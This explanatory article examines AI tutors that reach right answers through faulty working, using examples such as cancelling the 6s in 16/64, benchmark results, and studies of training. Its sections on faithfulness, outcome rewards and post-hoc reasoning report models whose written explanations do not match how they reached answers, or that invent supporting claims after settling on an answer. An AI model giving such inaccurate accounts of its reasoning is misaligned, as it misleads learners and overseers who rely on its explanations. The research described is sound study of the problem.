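# AI tutors that give right answers with faulty reasoning: risks to learning, safeguards and evaluation

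## What does it mean for a right answer to rest on faulty reasoning?

An AI tutor is a system built on a large language model that gives a learner explanations, hints or feedback. A large language model ("the model" from here on) is a program trained on text that produces its output piece by piece. When asked for help with a problem, the tutor usually gives a final answer and its working, meaning the steps and reasons it presents for that answer. The final answer can be correct while the working contains an invalid step, rule or assumption. Machine-learning papers call this a "false positive", because a marker who looks only at the answer would pass it. The error may not matter much to someone who just needs the answer, but it matters to a student who is trying to learn from the working.

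A classic example is simplifying 16/64 by crossing out the 6s, which leaves the correct answer, 1/4. The same method turns 13/39 into 1/9, but the correct answer is 1/3 because 39 is three times 13. Cancelling is valid only for common factors, which are numbers that multiply the whole numerator and the whole denominator. The 6 in 16 is added to 10, so it can't be cancelled this way.

A little algebra gives the exact conditions under which the bad rule succeeds. Write the top as 10a + b and the bottom as 10b + c. Crossing out b leaves a/c, and that equals the original fraction only when

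(10a + b) × c = a × (10b + c).

Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but cancelling the 3s in 13/39 gives 1/9, when the answer is 1/3. Cancelling the shared digit b in a fraction of the form (10a + b)/(10b + c) gives the right answer only when c(10a + b) = a(10b + c). Both sides equal 64 for 16/64, but they are 117 and 39 for 13/39. Saha, Gupta and colleagues (2023) study this equation in every number base in *Characterising Solutions of Anomalous Cancellation*. In base ten, excluding zeros and trivial cases such as 22/22, it has four solutions, which are 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. With the same exclusions, there are 720 fractions of this form, so the rule gives the right answer for one in 180.

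Suppose two students watch a tutor simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the 6s. The first copies down only the answer, and so learns one true fact but not how to simplify 13/39. The second copies the method, crosses out the 3s in 13/39 and writes 1/9. This student has no reason to doubt the rule, since it came from a tutor whose answer was right. If the next exercise happens to be 26/65, the rule will seem confirmed, because crossing out the 6s gives the correct answer, 2/5. Teachers call a wrong rule that a student applies across problems a misconception. On a transfer test, which gives students new problems without help, the first student leaves a blank, so a teacher can see the gap and fill it. With the second, the teacher has to work out which rule produced 1/9 and get the student to abandon it before teaching the right one.

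In sound working, every step follows and the method would also succeed on similar problems. The working can be sound or unsound and the final answer right or wrong, which gives four combinations. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026) use a similar classification for the output of the small models they trained in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*

| Final answer | Working | Example for 16/64 | What the student can notice |
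|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Sound | Divide top and bottom by 16 to get 1/4 | The answer agrees with the back of the book, and the steps survive checking |
| Wrong | Unsound | Subtract 10 from top and bottom to get 6/54, which is 1/9 | The answer disagrees with the book, which is a reason to search the steps |
| Wrong | Sound until the last line | Divide top and bottom by 16, then write the result as 1/14 | The answer disagrees with the book, and rereading turns up the slip |
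| Right | Unsound | Cross out the 6s to get 1/4 | The answer agrees with the book; only someone who already understands cancelling can see the fault |

Looking up the answer is the one check that nearly every student can do, and in the bottom row it gives false reassurance. Even people well past school fractions can leave the fault unchallenged. The foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017) retells a story from Haim Shapira, who once crossed out the 6s in 16/64 in front of an engineering faculty's probability class. No student commented for more than a minute and a half. This is only an anecdote, and some students may have noticed but kept quiet.

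### Soundness and faithfulness

"Faulty reasoning" can mean unsound working or an unfaithful explanation, and the two are easy to confuse. Working is unsound if its steps would not convince a careful mathematician, which any competent reader can judge from the page. An explanation is unfaithful if it does not describe how the model actually reached its answer, and checking that requires evidence beyond the written explanation.

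A model can show sound working that is not faithful, meaning that the working does not describe how the model reached its answer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the company traced the internal computations of its model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model ran several paths in parallel, including one that estimated the sum and another that determined its last digit, then combined them into 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which is valid but differs from the method found by the tracing. Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a method not taught in school when they examined three mid-sized models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. These models store numbers along a kind of helix and appear to add them by manipulating the helices, in what the paper calls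 a "Clock" algorithm.

A toy experiment by Wang and colleagues illustrates the opposite case, an explanation that is faithful but unsound. Their models do arithmetic in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 96. Given 2 × 9 − 19, a model should write 18 − 19 and then 96, because −1 wraps round to 96. Suppose an experimenter changes the written 18 to 30. If the model works from that written step, it will answer 11. Its explanation is then faithful, because the answer comes from the written step, but unsound, because 2 × 9 is not 30. If the model instead computes directly from the question, it will still answer 96, which is a right answer with unsound working. The experiment found both behaviours. When the training data contained few errors, nearly every such change to the written step changed the answer.

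Researchers use the same test on full-sized models. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) lists the usual versions: inserting a mistake into the reasoning, asking for the answer before the reasoning starts, or replacing the reasoning with meaningless filler. If the answer stays the same, the model probably did not rely on the written steps to reach it.

Claims about faithfulness are less certain without an intervention of this kind. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two experts label more than a thousand pieces of reasoning from four models. The experts judged 605 explanations faithful and 185 unfaithful among the correct answers, and 189 faithful and 204 unfaithful among the wrong ones. They agreed with each other closely, but they judged only the text, without observing what happened inside the models. One of their two grounds for labelling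 an explanation "unfaithful" was a break in the logic, so the labels partly measure whether the reasoning is sound. The counts are decent evidence that a correct answer doesn't guarantee good reasoning, but they are a weaker measure of faithfulness itself.

For the learner, the soundness of the explanation matters most. A student who learns carrying from an explanation of 36 + 59 has learned a method that works on every sum, even if the model reached 95 some other way. But if the model used a bad method and described it faithfully, the student would be taught that method.

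Whether a tutor's explanation is faithful to the method it actually used matters to anyone who has to predict where it will go wrong next. People add on paper from the right, so they know each carry before they need it. Models write the leftmost digit first and have to anticipate the carry. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) finds that they do this with a shortcut that takes only the next digit into account. The shortcut becomes fragile when there are more than two numbers to add, and the models' accuracy fell as the list of numbers grew, in line with what the shortcut predicts. A school could not have foreseen this from an explanation that described carrying the 1 in the usual way.

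Unfaithful explanations may be especially likely in tutoring. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), summarising earlier work, reports that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to get the answer. A current model can do many school exercises without writing anything down, so the steps it shows a pupil may well not be how it reached the answer. This is an inference that none of these studies tested on pupils' exercises. *FaithCoT-Bench* is consistent with it, though, reporting higher rates of unfaithful reasoning on very easy problems as well as very hard ones. The model's own uncertainty may be a partial warning sign. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that less faithful answers tended to come with a wider spread of probability over the possible answers, but students can't see that spread in the chat window.

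### Six kinds of unsound working

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined the kinds of unsound steps models take in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*. They took a small model trained with rewards only for correct final answers and collected 680 of its solutions to 170 mathematics problems, many from competitions. Four annotators searched these for correct answers with faulty working. They found six kinds of faulty working, with 131 instances in total. Most of the examples below are simpler than the problems in the study.

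- Overgeneralising from cases (21 instances). A tutor measures the angles of three triangles, gets 180° each time and declares the rule for all triangles. The rule is true. But n² + n + 41 is also prime for n = 1, 2, 3 and every whole number up to 39, and at 40 it fails.
- Errors that do not affect the outcome (15). The tutor finds x = −5 where x is really 5, and the question asks only for the size of x, ignoring its sign.
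- Ignored preconditions (34). Asked for the larger solution of x² = 5x, the tutor divides both sides by x and gets 5. Dividing by x is allowed only when x is not 0, and 0 is the other solution. A student who copies the move will lose it when the question asks for both.
- Unverified assumptions (18). Asked for the largest area a rectangle can have with a perimeter of 20 cm, the tutor assumes a square, gives no reason, and gets 25 cm². With 20 m of fence on three sides of a pen and a wall on the fourth, the square gives about 44 m², and a 5 by 10 rectangle gives 50.
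- Numerical coincidence (22). The 16/64 cancellation is the paper's own illustration. In another case the working arrives at a probability of 9/20 when the true value is 7/22, but the question asks for the numerator plus the denominator, and both come to 29.
- Unexplained jumps (21), the "Miracle Steps" of the title. The working sets up a wrong equation, solves it to get x = −827, and on the next line announces x = 73, which is correct.

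Coincidences can be much harder to spot than a shared digit. In one problem in the paper, each round reflects a point in the x-axis, shifts it up 2, then reflects it in the y-axis. After six rounds the point is at (−7, −1), and the question is where it began. The model undid the steps one at a time but counted each step as a whole round, so it went back only two rounds instead of six. Its answer, (−7, −1), was still right because every two rounds return the point to where it started. A pupil following this solution would see correct reflections, correct arithmetic and a correct answer. If the last reflection were in the x-axis instead, each round would move the point down 2, and the same miscount would give a wrong answer because it would undo only 4 of the 12 units.

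These six kinds of flaw are not equally bad for a learner. A sign error that later cancels out leaves the method intact, so a student who copies the method will mostly be fine. An unexplained jump gives the student nothing usable to copy, though it may suggest that steps need not lead to the answer. The ignored precondition looks like the worst for a classroom, because it was the most common and each line is a move the student has seen work many times. The number of instances also depends on how strict the marker is. Plenty of teachers would accept an unstated "x is not 0" in a problem where it could not matter, but the annotators were stricter. The proportions come from one small model on hard problems and could be quite different for a stronger model helping with homework, but the six kinds plainly have school-level versions.

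### Where tutors used to get their steps

Rule-based computer tutors, which predate language models by decades, were unlikely to have this fault. A rule-based tutor contains an expert model, a hand-written set of rules for solving the problems it teaches. For simplifying fractions, one rule might find a common factor and another divide the top and bottom by it. The system uses the rules to produce its own solution, check each step the student enters, and give hints based on the next rule. Because its answers and explanations come from the same rules, it could recommend digit-cancelling only if a programmer had written that in.

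Rule-based tutors covered a limited range of topics because people had to build each one by hand. Apprentice Tutors, a rule-based platform for college algebra, supplied 22 types of problem for a comparison by Gupta, Reddig and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Final Answers*. A language model will attempt any problem a student types in, however it is worded, and respond to a half-formed question about it. But it generates its explanation as likely text, not from a library of checked rules. When Gupta and colleagues tested five OpenAI models, all now old, the models got 85.5% of the final answers right as problem solvers. In separate sessions where evaluators played the student, only 56.6% of the tutoring dialogues were correct from start to finish. A single error anywhere in a dialogue was enough to fail it, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how often the models reached right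 answers through faulty reasoning.

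## How often do current AI models do this?

To measure how often a model reaches right answers through faulty reasoning, researchers collect its solutions, set aside those with a wrong final answer, and read every step of the rest to find the share with unsound working. A computer can mark thousands of final answers in seconds, but reading steps takes experts, so far fewer studies report this share than accuracy. The strongest models now rarely make this mistake on school mathematics. The share is higher for weaker models and harder subjects, and it also depends on how strict the marker is.

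Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, can't show how often right answers come with unsound working. Suppose two tutors each get 95 of 100 exercises right, but the first has unsound working behind one of those 95 answers and the second behind 19. Both are 95% accurate, but about 1% of the first tutor's right answers have unsound working, compared with 20% of the second's.

Models with similar scores for final answers can also differ widely in how well they write proofs. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026), GPT-4.1, DeepSeek 3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 87.6%, 91.5% and 91% on MATH 500, a set of competition problems marked by final answer. They scored 35%, 49% and 94% on a task that required short logic proofs, which a program checked line by line. Some of the difference between the two sets of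 scores may have nothing to do with careless steps, because formal logic is a different subject from competition mathematics.

### How small error rates add up

A model that rarely gets a step wrong can still produce a fair number of flawed solutions. If each step has a 99% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a ten-step solution has about a 90% chance (0.99¹⁰) of containing no errors, and a twenty-step solution has about an 82% chance. If each step has a 99.9% chance of being correct, the ten-step figure rises to about 99%.

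Many of those flawed solutions will end in a wrong answer, though, and so drop out of the count. Let p be the chance that a step is wrong, and s the chance that a wrong step spoils the final answer. In a solution of n steps, again assuming independence, the share of right answers with at least one wrong step is

1 − [(1 − p) / (1 − ps)]ⁿ.

With ten steps and a 1% chance of error at each (p = 1%), the share of right answers that contain a wrong step is 9.6% if wrong steps never spoil the answer, 4.9% if half of them do, and 1.0% if nine in ten do. How often they do depends on the form of the question. An error in the middle of a long calculation usually changes the final number, but a yes-or-no question has only two possible answers, so a faulty argument can easily reach the right one.

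### Engineering problems

The most detailed recent measurements come from *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of university engineering problems that records the correct value at every stage of a problem as well as at the end. Its October 2026 version covers eleven models. The benchmark has 150 templates, each a short Python program that picks realistic numbers, writes a problem and works out the full solution. One template, for example, picks a rainfall intensity and a type of land and asks for the peak flow of storm water. Three experts in the relevant branch of engineering all had to approve each template, which took six rounds of review. To check the experts, the researchers slipped four faulty templates into each branch's set, and every expert rejected all four. Each model then attempted 15 versions of every template, or 2,250 problems.

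A program checks the arithmetic that a model displays. It redoes each calculation written out in numbers, using the numbers shown, and flags any result that is not a correct rounding. For example, it flags 0.92979^(2/3) = 0.95300 because the true value is 0.95263, but it accepts 0.9526. The program checked 6,875 calculations in the benchmark's own reference solutions and flagged none.

| Model | Final-answer accuracy | Right answers with a flagged calculation | Calculations read per solution |
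|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 98.8% | 0.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.7% | 14.3% | 5.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 98.0% | 0.7% | 2.8 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 97.2% | 1.9% | 4.7 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.9% | 7.5% | 3.3 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 96.9% | 5.8% | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.0% | 1.8% | 5.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 94.2% | 9.9% | 3.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 91.7% | 6.9% | 3.5 |
| Qwen3-235B-2507 | 89.9% | 23.2% | 10.2 |
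| gpt-oss-20b | 80.8% | 14.7% | 3.8 |

The models in the first two rows, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5, are about equally accurate in their final answers, but the program flagged a calculation in 0.6% of DeepSeek's right answers and 14.3% of Claude's. A model that writes out more arithmetic has more chances to make a mistake, which probably explains a good part of the 23.2% for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. It doesn't explain Claude's rate, because GLM-5.3 writes out slightly more arithmetic than Claude and has a flag in only 1.8% of its right answers.

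Most of the flags are real. A domain expert ruled on 189 and upheld 171, about 90%. The proportion upheld varied by model, from 19 of 20 for Claude Sonnet 5 to 12 of 19 for GLM-5.3-Flash. Gull and colleagues tested whether models were carrying extra digits from an earlier line and printing only the rounded ones, which would make a flag a false alarm. This explained 12 of the 3,077 flags on right answers.

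But a real slip can be trivial. The program flags an error in the fourth decimal place just as it flags a result that is off by a factor of ten. With a small error like the first, a student who redoes the calculation may be puzzled to get a different number but will still learn the right method. The share of Claude Sonnet 5's right answers that would teach a student a bad rule is therefore likely to be far smaller than 14.3%.

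The program also misses errors. Fifteen experts read through, step by step, 300 solutions from five models outside the main comparison, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.7 and the much older Llama 3.1 70B. They marked 178 wrong steps in solutions with right answers. The researchers compared these marks with the results of the arithmetic check and a second check, in which another language model judges the remaining steps. Together, the two checks found only 36% of the wrong steps. The arithmetic check alone, in the form used for the table above, found 43%. Both figures suggest that the table undercounts errors, although a tester who has hand-marked a sample can correct for misses. Because the paper counts only steps, and one solution may contain several wrong ones, the 178 steps can't be converted into the share of right answers with flawed reasoning.

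Of the 178 wrong steps the experts marked in engineering solutions with right answers, 175 were calculation slips and three were other kinds of error. The low count of other errors is reassuring, and because people made these judgments, it can't be the result of a program that checks only numbers. But it may be partly due to the subject. An engineering answer is often a number with three or four significant digits, which a wrong formula will seldom produce by luck. School exercises often have small whole numbers or simple fractions as answers, so coincidences like 16/64 are more likely.

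Automatic checks are also worst at catching errors in the stated rule. In a separate test, Gull and colleagues took 60 clean solutions and misstated a rule in each without changing any digits. One solution calculated the hydraulic radius of a channel, which is the area of the flow (A) divided by the length of the channel's wetted edge (P). The altered line gave the formula as P/A, but the calculation beneath it still divided A by P (6.48 by 7.5) and got the correct 0.864 m. The arithmetic check caught none of the 60. Four language models each judged the altered steps one at a time, and the best identified 22 of the 60 as errors.

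### Mathematics from grade school to olympiads

In December 2024, *ProcessBench* (2024) counted how many right-answer solutions contained a wrong step in four sets of mathematics problems, though its figures are now old. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, 7 of 200 did, or 3.5%. The share rose to 18.8% on MATH, which contains high-school competition problems, then to 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH, two sets of olympiad-style problems. Solutions to harder problems were also longer, so there were more places to go wrong.

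Models have improved a lot since then, and the 3.5% on grade-school problems is probably well above the current rate for the strongest ones. On roughly the easiest third of the engineering templates, which are still university problems, the four most accurate models scored above 99%. Gull and colleagues also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on a smaller set of 450 problems. When it could reason before replying, 2.7% of its right answers had a flagged calculation, including last-digit slips. A typical school exercise has fewer steps and easier numbers, so the rate there is probably lower, but a new count on school exercises would be better evidence.

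In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave 80 olympiad problems from 2024 onwards to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, three of the best models available at the time, and kept 200 solutions. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours grading the 1,860 steps and passed 58% of them. The solutions tended to start well and go wrong after a few steps. Claude Sonnet 4 got more than half of its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were entirely correct.

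These figures look worse than any above, but they measure something different. More than three-quarters of the solutions were to open-ended problems, where the argument is itself the answer, so there was often no separate final answer that could be right despite faulty working. The graders also counted any step that relied on an earlier mistake as wrong, which raises the number of errors. The results do show that real errors can be far from independent, contrary to the earlier assumption. The solutions averaged about nine steps, and if each step had an independent 58% chance of being right, fewer than one solution in a hundred would be free of errors. For Claude Sonnet 4, more than one in twenty were, even though its solutions were longer and it had the lowest share of correct steps of the three models. Errors cluster in some solutions and leave others untouched, so multiplying the chances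 for each step overstates how many solutions contain a flaw.

Mang and colleagues, whose six kinds of unsound working appeared earlier, also tested leading models from 2025. They counted right answers with unsound working on 32 questions:

| Model | Right answers with unsound working | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4 of 29 | 14% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 11 of 26 | 42% |
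| o4-mini | 12 of 25 | 48% |

The researchers selected these questions to provoke the fault, so the rates should not be quoted as everyday rates. Their small model had attempted each question 32 times, and a question qualified only if the model had reached the right answer at least once and had used unsound working every time it did. Each question therefore has a known bad route to the right answer, and a good route is hard to find. Strong models also took such bad routes in 2025, some more than others. The samples are also tiny. With 4 cases in 29, GPT-5's true rate on questions like these could be anywhere from about 5% to 30%.

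A model that knows a rule may still break it in the middle of a solution. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that models often wrote a logical error into a proof and then rejected the same inference when asked about it separately. Even the top models did this. If a school tests a tutor by quizzing it on individual rules, with questions such as "can you divide both sides by x?", the tutor could get a perfect score and still break one of those rules in its worked solutions.

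### Tutoring conversations

All of these studies examined written solutions, whereas a tutor talks with a student. Gupta and colleagues collected 150 tutoring dialogues by trying 30 problems with each of the five models. The dialogues are out of date, since the newest model was o1-preview, but they allow a rough calculation of how often an AI tutor gives a right answer with faulty reasoning in an actual session.

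The final answer was right in 133 of the dialogues, or 88.6% by the paper's rounding. On average, two reviewers judged 85 dialogues entirely correct, the 56.6% mentioned earlier. Even if all 85 ended in a right answer, at least 133 − 85 = 48 of the right-answer dialogues, or 36%, contained an error.

The same subtraction for single models gives about 44% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 20% for GPT-4o. These figures are rough because each model had fewer than 30 dialogues with right answers. The reviewers also did not always see the same errors, and one passed 22 of o1-preview's 30 dialogues while the other passed 15.

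"Some error" covers more than unsound working. The reviewers also noted models that rejected a student's correct answer or marked a correct intermediate step as wrong. Their summary of the patterns they noticed named only six cases out of 133 (4.5%) with inaccurate steps before a right final answer. Because that summary may have left cases out, the share of right-answer dialogues with unsound working was probably between 4.5% and 36%. Even 4.5% would be too high for a tutor that a whole school relies on.

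### The model behind the product, repeated tries and diagrams

The tutoring product a school buys may run a smaller or older model than the best one available. To save time or money, it may also leave off reasoning, a feature that lets many models write a private draft before they reply. In the tests by Gull and colleagues, turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy from 95.1% to 99.7% and cut the share of its right answers with a flagged calculation from 11.7% to 2.7%. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, that share fell from 12.5% to 6.7%. Two tutors that advertise the same model could therefore differ fourfold in how often their working contains a mistake.

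Offering the models a Python interpreter for calculations made less difference. The share for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 12.5% to 9.4%. Claude Sonnet 5 used the interpreter on two-thirds of the problems, but its share fell only from 13.6% to 12.8%. The models could choose whether to use the tool, so a product that forced every calculation through it might do better.

A tutor answers the same kind of question many times, so it needs to be right consistently. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a Google study from November 2026, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, grouped into families of four similar ones. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. Compounding explains most of that drop, since four independent tries, each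 with a 97% chance of success, would all succeed about 89% of the time.

The engineering results follow the same pattern across 15 versions of each problem template. GPT-5.4 mini was right 96.9% of the time but solved all 15 versions of only 72% of the templates. If its errors were independent, that figure would be about 62%, so its failures cluster in certain types of problem. A tester who finds one bad answer should therefore try more problems of the same type before moving on.

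Both results concern final answers, but the same arithmetic applies to working. Suppose 2% of a tutor's right answers rest on unsound working, and each of 30 students asks for one worked solution. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one student gets a faulty solution is 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. A student who reads 200 right-answer solutions over a school year would see about four faulty ones. A teacher who tested the tutor on ten exercises beforehand would most likely have seen none.

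Diagrams are the clearest remaining weakness. In the study by Kelly and colleagues, errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text. For example, several models answered incorrectly when asked how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture had no steam rising from them. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 questions about images that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses.

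Students regularly photograph geometry problems, graphs and circuit diagrams, and a tutor can misread the picture but still give the right answer. If a pupil uploads a drawing of two triangles of the same shape and asks which has the larger area, a tutor that mistakes a slanted side for the height will get both areas wrong but still pick the right triangle. The pupil will have learned to use the slanted side as the height. How often this happens is unknown. Gull and colleagues used only text problems, and Pandit and colleagues left out any problem that needed an image, so neither study's figures apply to a tutor working from a photograph.

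## Why do models reach right answers by faulty routes?

Many faults in a model's working are slips that happen not to change the final answer, like most of those the experts found in the engineering solutions. But when a model makes an unexplained jump to the answer, the answer must come from something other than the written steps. The model may have the answer, or a good guess at it, before it writes any working. Training that rewards right answers regardless of how the model reached them does little to discourage such jumps. A tutor may also receive the answer from its operator and then write steps to fit it.

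### Recalling the answer

Mang and colleagues tested how often their small model could find the right answer without any working. They made it write only a final answer and used a search to list its 64 most probable answers. For one problem from the AIME, an American competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, the list included 1012, 675, 1350, 808 and the correct answer, 809. Across four sets of problems, the list included the correct answer for between 33% and 73% of problems. It did so for 83% of problems where the model's full solution had contained an unexplained jump, compared with 63% where the working was faulty in other ways.

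This suggests that a jump could happen when a derivation goes wrong and the model then writes an answer it could have given at the start. But the list shows only that the answer was available, which could have several explanations.

One possible explanation is that the problems were easy enough to solve in a single step. The researchers doubt this, because the model solved fewer than 20% of the competition problems on one try, even when it wrote out its working. Their argument is weaker than it looks, because 90 of the 170 problems they had annotated came from the two easier sets, and some of the competition problems may also be easy despite the low average.

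Luck is a much less likely explanation. Sixty-four different random guesses between 0 and 999 would include the right answer about 6% of the time, far below the lowest rate in the study. Many answers in OlympiadBench, another of the sets, are formulas or intervals, which are even harder to guess at random.

The model could also have made an informed estimate, using cues in the question to narrow the range. Mang and colleagues point out that recall was about as high on OlympiadBench as on the AIME, even though OlympiadBench's answers are far more varied. They also note that the lists differ from problem to problem, which suggests some knowledge of the particular problem. But for a problem with the answer 540, the list included 480, 600, 840, 900, 960 and 1080, and estimation would also produce round numbers of about the right size.

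The researchers think memorisation probably contributed, meaning that the question and its answer appeared in the training text and the model learned the answer without the derivation. They acknowledge that their evidence is only a correlation. It may also be weak, since their hand-labelled set held just 21 unexplained jumps, so a gap of 20 points is about four problems. The experiment makes blind guessing very unlikely but can't distinguish memory from estimation. Repeating it on problems published after the model's training ended would help to tell them apart. If memory is the main cause, the fault should be most common on exercises that are widely available online, including many that schools set.

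### Rewarding only the answer

After a model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes two ways of scoring. An outcome reward is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A process reward adds up separate scores for the steps.

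Suppose a model makes four attempts at simplifying 16/64. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with the group's average, then makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. For simplicity, the process reward here is 1 only if every step is sound.

| Attempt | Outcome reward | Compared with average | Process reward | Compared with average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
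| Divides top and bottom by 16, gets 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | 1 | +0.75 |
| Crosses out the 6s, gets 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Gets into a muddle, then writes a remembered 1/4 | 1 | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Subtracts 10 from top and bottom, gets 1/9 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −0.25 |

With the outcome reward, the first three attempts get exactly the same encouragement. With the process reward, only the first gets any.

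Over thousands of problems, an outcome reward would still discourage crossing out digits, because the trick fails on nearly all other fractions. It is much worse at removing faults that rarely change an answer, such as failing to check that x is not 0. It also can't discourage recalling a correct answer from memory, which earns the full reward every time.

This may be why some studies find outcome rewards less harmful than the example suggests. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that right answers almost always came with valid reasoning on the MATH-500 competition problems, because invalid reasoning seldom produces the correct answer when so many answers are possible. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that outcome-only training increased the number of problems that a model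 could answer correctly with correct reasoning. Both studies used other language models to judge the reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions offer less protection against faulty reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) gives an example from physics. A picture showed two magnets with their south poles facing each other, so they would repel, but the model described a north pole facing a south pole and concluded that they attract. It still chose the correct option, so it would have earned full marks under a reward based only on the final answer.

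Outcome rewards can also make working less useful to a reader without making it wrong. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained small models on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. Accuracy improved, but on 19 of the tasks, cutting the written reasoning short affected the model's answer less after training than before. On 17 tasks, it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone. On one task involving grids of numbers, for example, the reasoning shrank to a vague plan with no intermediate results.

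Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy had improved by more than 50 points. On many of the other tasks, a model trained to answer directly did about as well, so the written steps could add little. Showing the model a few good worked solutions before reinforcement learning improved both measures. Adding the measures to the reward also improved them, without reducing accuracy.

### What changes when training scores the steps

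Mang and colleagues trained two copies of a model with 4 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. One copy received an outcome reward. The other's reward was a score from 0 to 10 for its whole solution. A second small model gave this score, using a marking scheme that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had written for each problem.

The researchers then gave each copy 1,024 tries at every problem in the 2024 AIME and counted a problem as solved if at least one try had both a right answer and working that passed inspection. The success rate was 26.7% with outcome rewards and 62.6% with step scoring, or roughly 8 and 19 of the 30 problems. Across the test problems, unexplained jumps fell from 175 to 50 and ignored preconditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, probably because the model wrote out more steps and so had more chances to slip. This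 is a good trade-off for students because such slips leave the method intact.

A tutor shows a student one solution, so success within 1,024 tries is a poor guide to what the student will see. Step scoring also did not eliminate right answers with faulty working. The better copy solved about 84% of the AIME problems when only final answers are counted, but for about one AIME problem in five, all of its right answers had working that failed the inspection.

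Gemini also carried out the inspection, so the second copy might simply have learned to produce solutions that Gemini would pass. Human markers checked 859 of the right-answer solutions. Gemini had passed 9 of the 304 they found faulty and rejected 93 of the 555 they found sound. Eight of the nine wrongly passed solutions came from the copy trained on outcomes, so bias in Gemini's checking probably doesn't explain the improvement. The improvement may have come from the knowledge that a much stronger model put into the marking schemes, rather than from scoring steps. The researchers say they can't fully separate the two.

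The trends were similar in a model with 8 billion parameters, which is still small. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a much larger model, which the Chinese company DeepSeek rewarded for the quality of its proofs. A trained verifier looks for faults in each proof, and a second check tests whether the reported faults are real. The model did well on competition mathematics, so step scoring can work in large models. That result doesn't show how much step scoring reduces right answers with unsound working, and direct comparisons of the two kinds of reward still mostly use small models.

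Process rewards are only as reliable as the model that scores the steps. According to *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026), scoring models often give high marks to plausible but incorrect steps. One cause is that even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first error, so the training data contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones. Training can also go wrong when only the steps are scored. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model trained only on process rewards often wrote long solutions that contradicted themselves, even though each step looked reasonable. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) concludes that step scores work best when the final answer also counts.

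A scorer is most reliable where a program can check the steps. *Correct Answers from Sound Reasoning* (2026) checked steps this way in chess, where an engine can test each claim about a position. A program could check much of school arithmetic and algebra similarly, but it is harder for a program to judge an explanation of why a rule applies.

### Working backwards from an answer

A model can settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) recorded the internal activity of five small models just before they began to reason about two-choice questions. They then applied a simple formula to that activity to predict the final answer. Given one question that a model would go on to answer "yes" and another that it would answer "no", the formula picked out which was which more than 90% of the time on most tasks.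 It did worse on logic questions, at 69% to 88%, where writing out the reasoning helped the models most.

The researchers then pushed the models' internal activity towards the wrong answer. The models often switched to that answer, and their reasoning changed to match. One generated the false claim that the footballer Lionel Messi is a basketball player, which supported its new answer to a question about sport. In other cases the stated facts were true but the conclusion didn't follow from them. A reasoning model changed its answer much less often under the same treatment, so these results may not apply to the strongest current models.

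When a model settles on an answer at the start, its reasoning is more likely to contain a flaw, even if the answer is right. Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, interrupted two mid-sized models at regular points in their reasoning and asked for an answer each time. Among right answers to common-sense questions, the reasoning was flawed in 12.5% of cases where the model settled early, compared with 3.7% of those where its confidence grew gradually. The difference was much smaller on two of the other three tests, which covered graduate-level science and multi-step puzzles.

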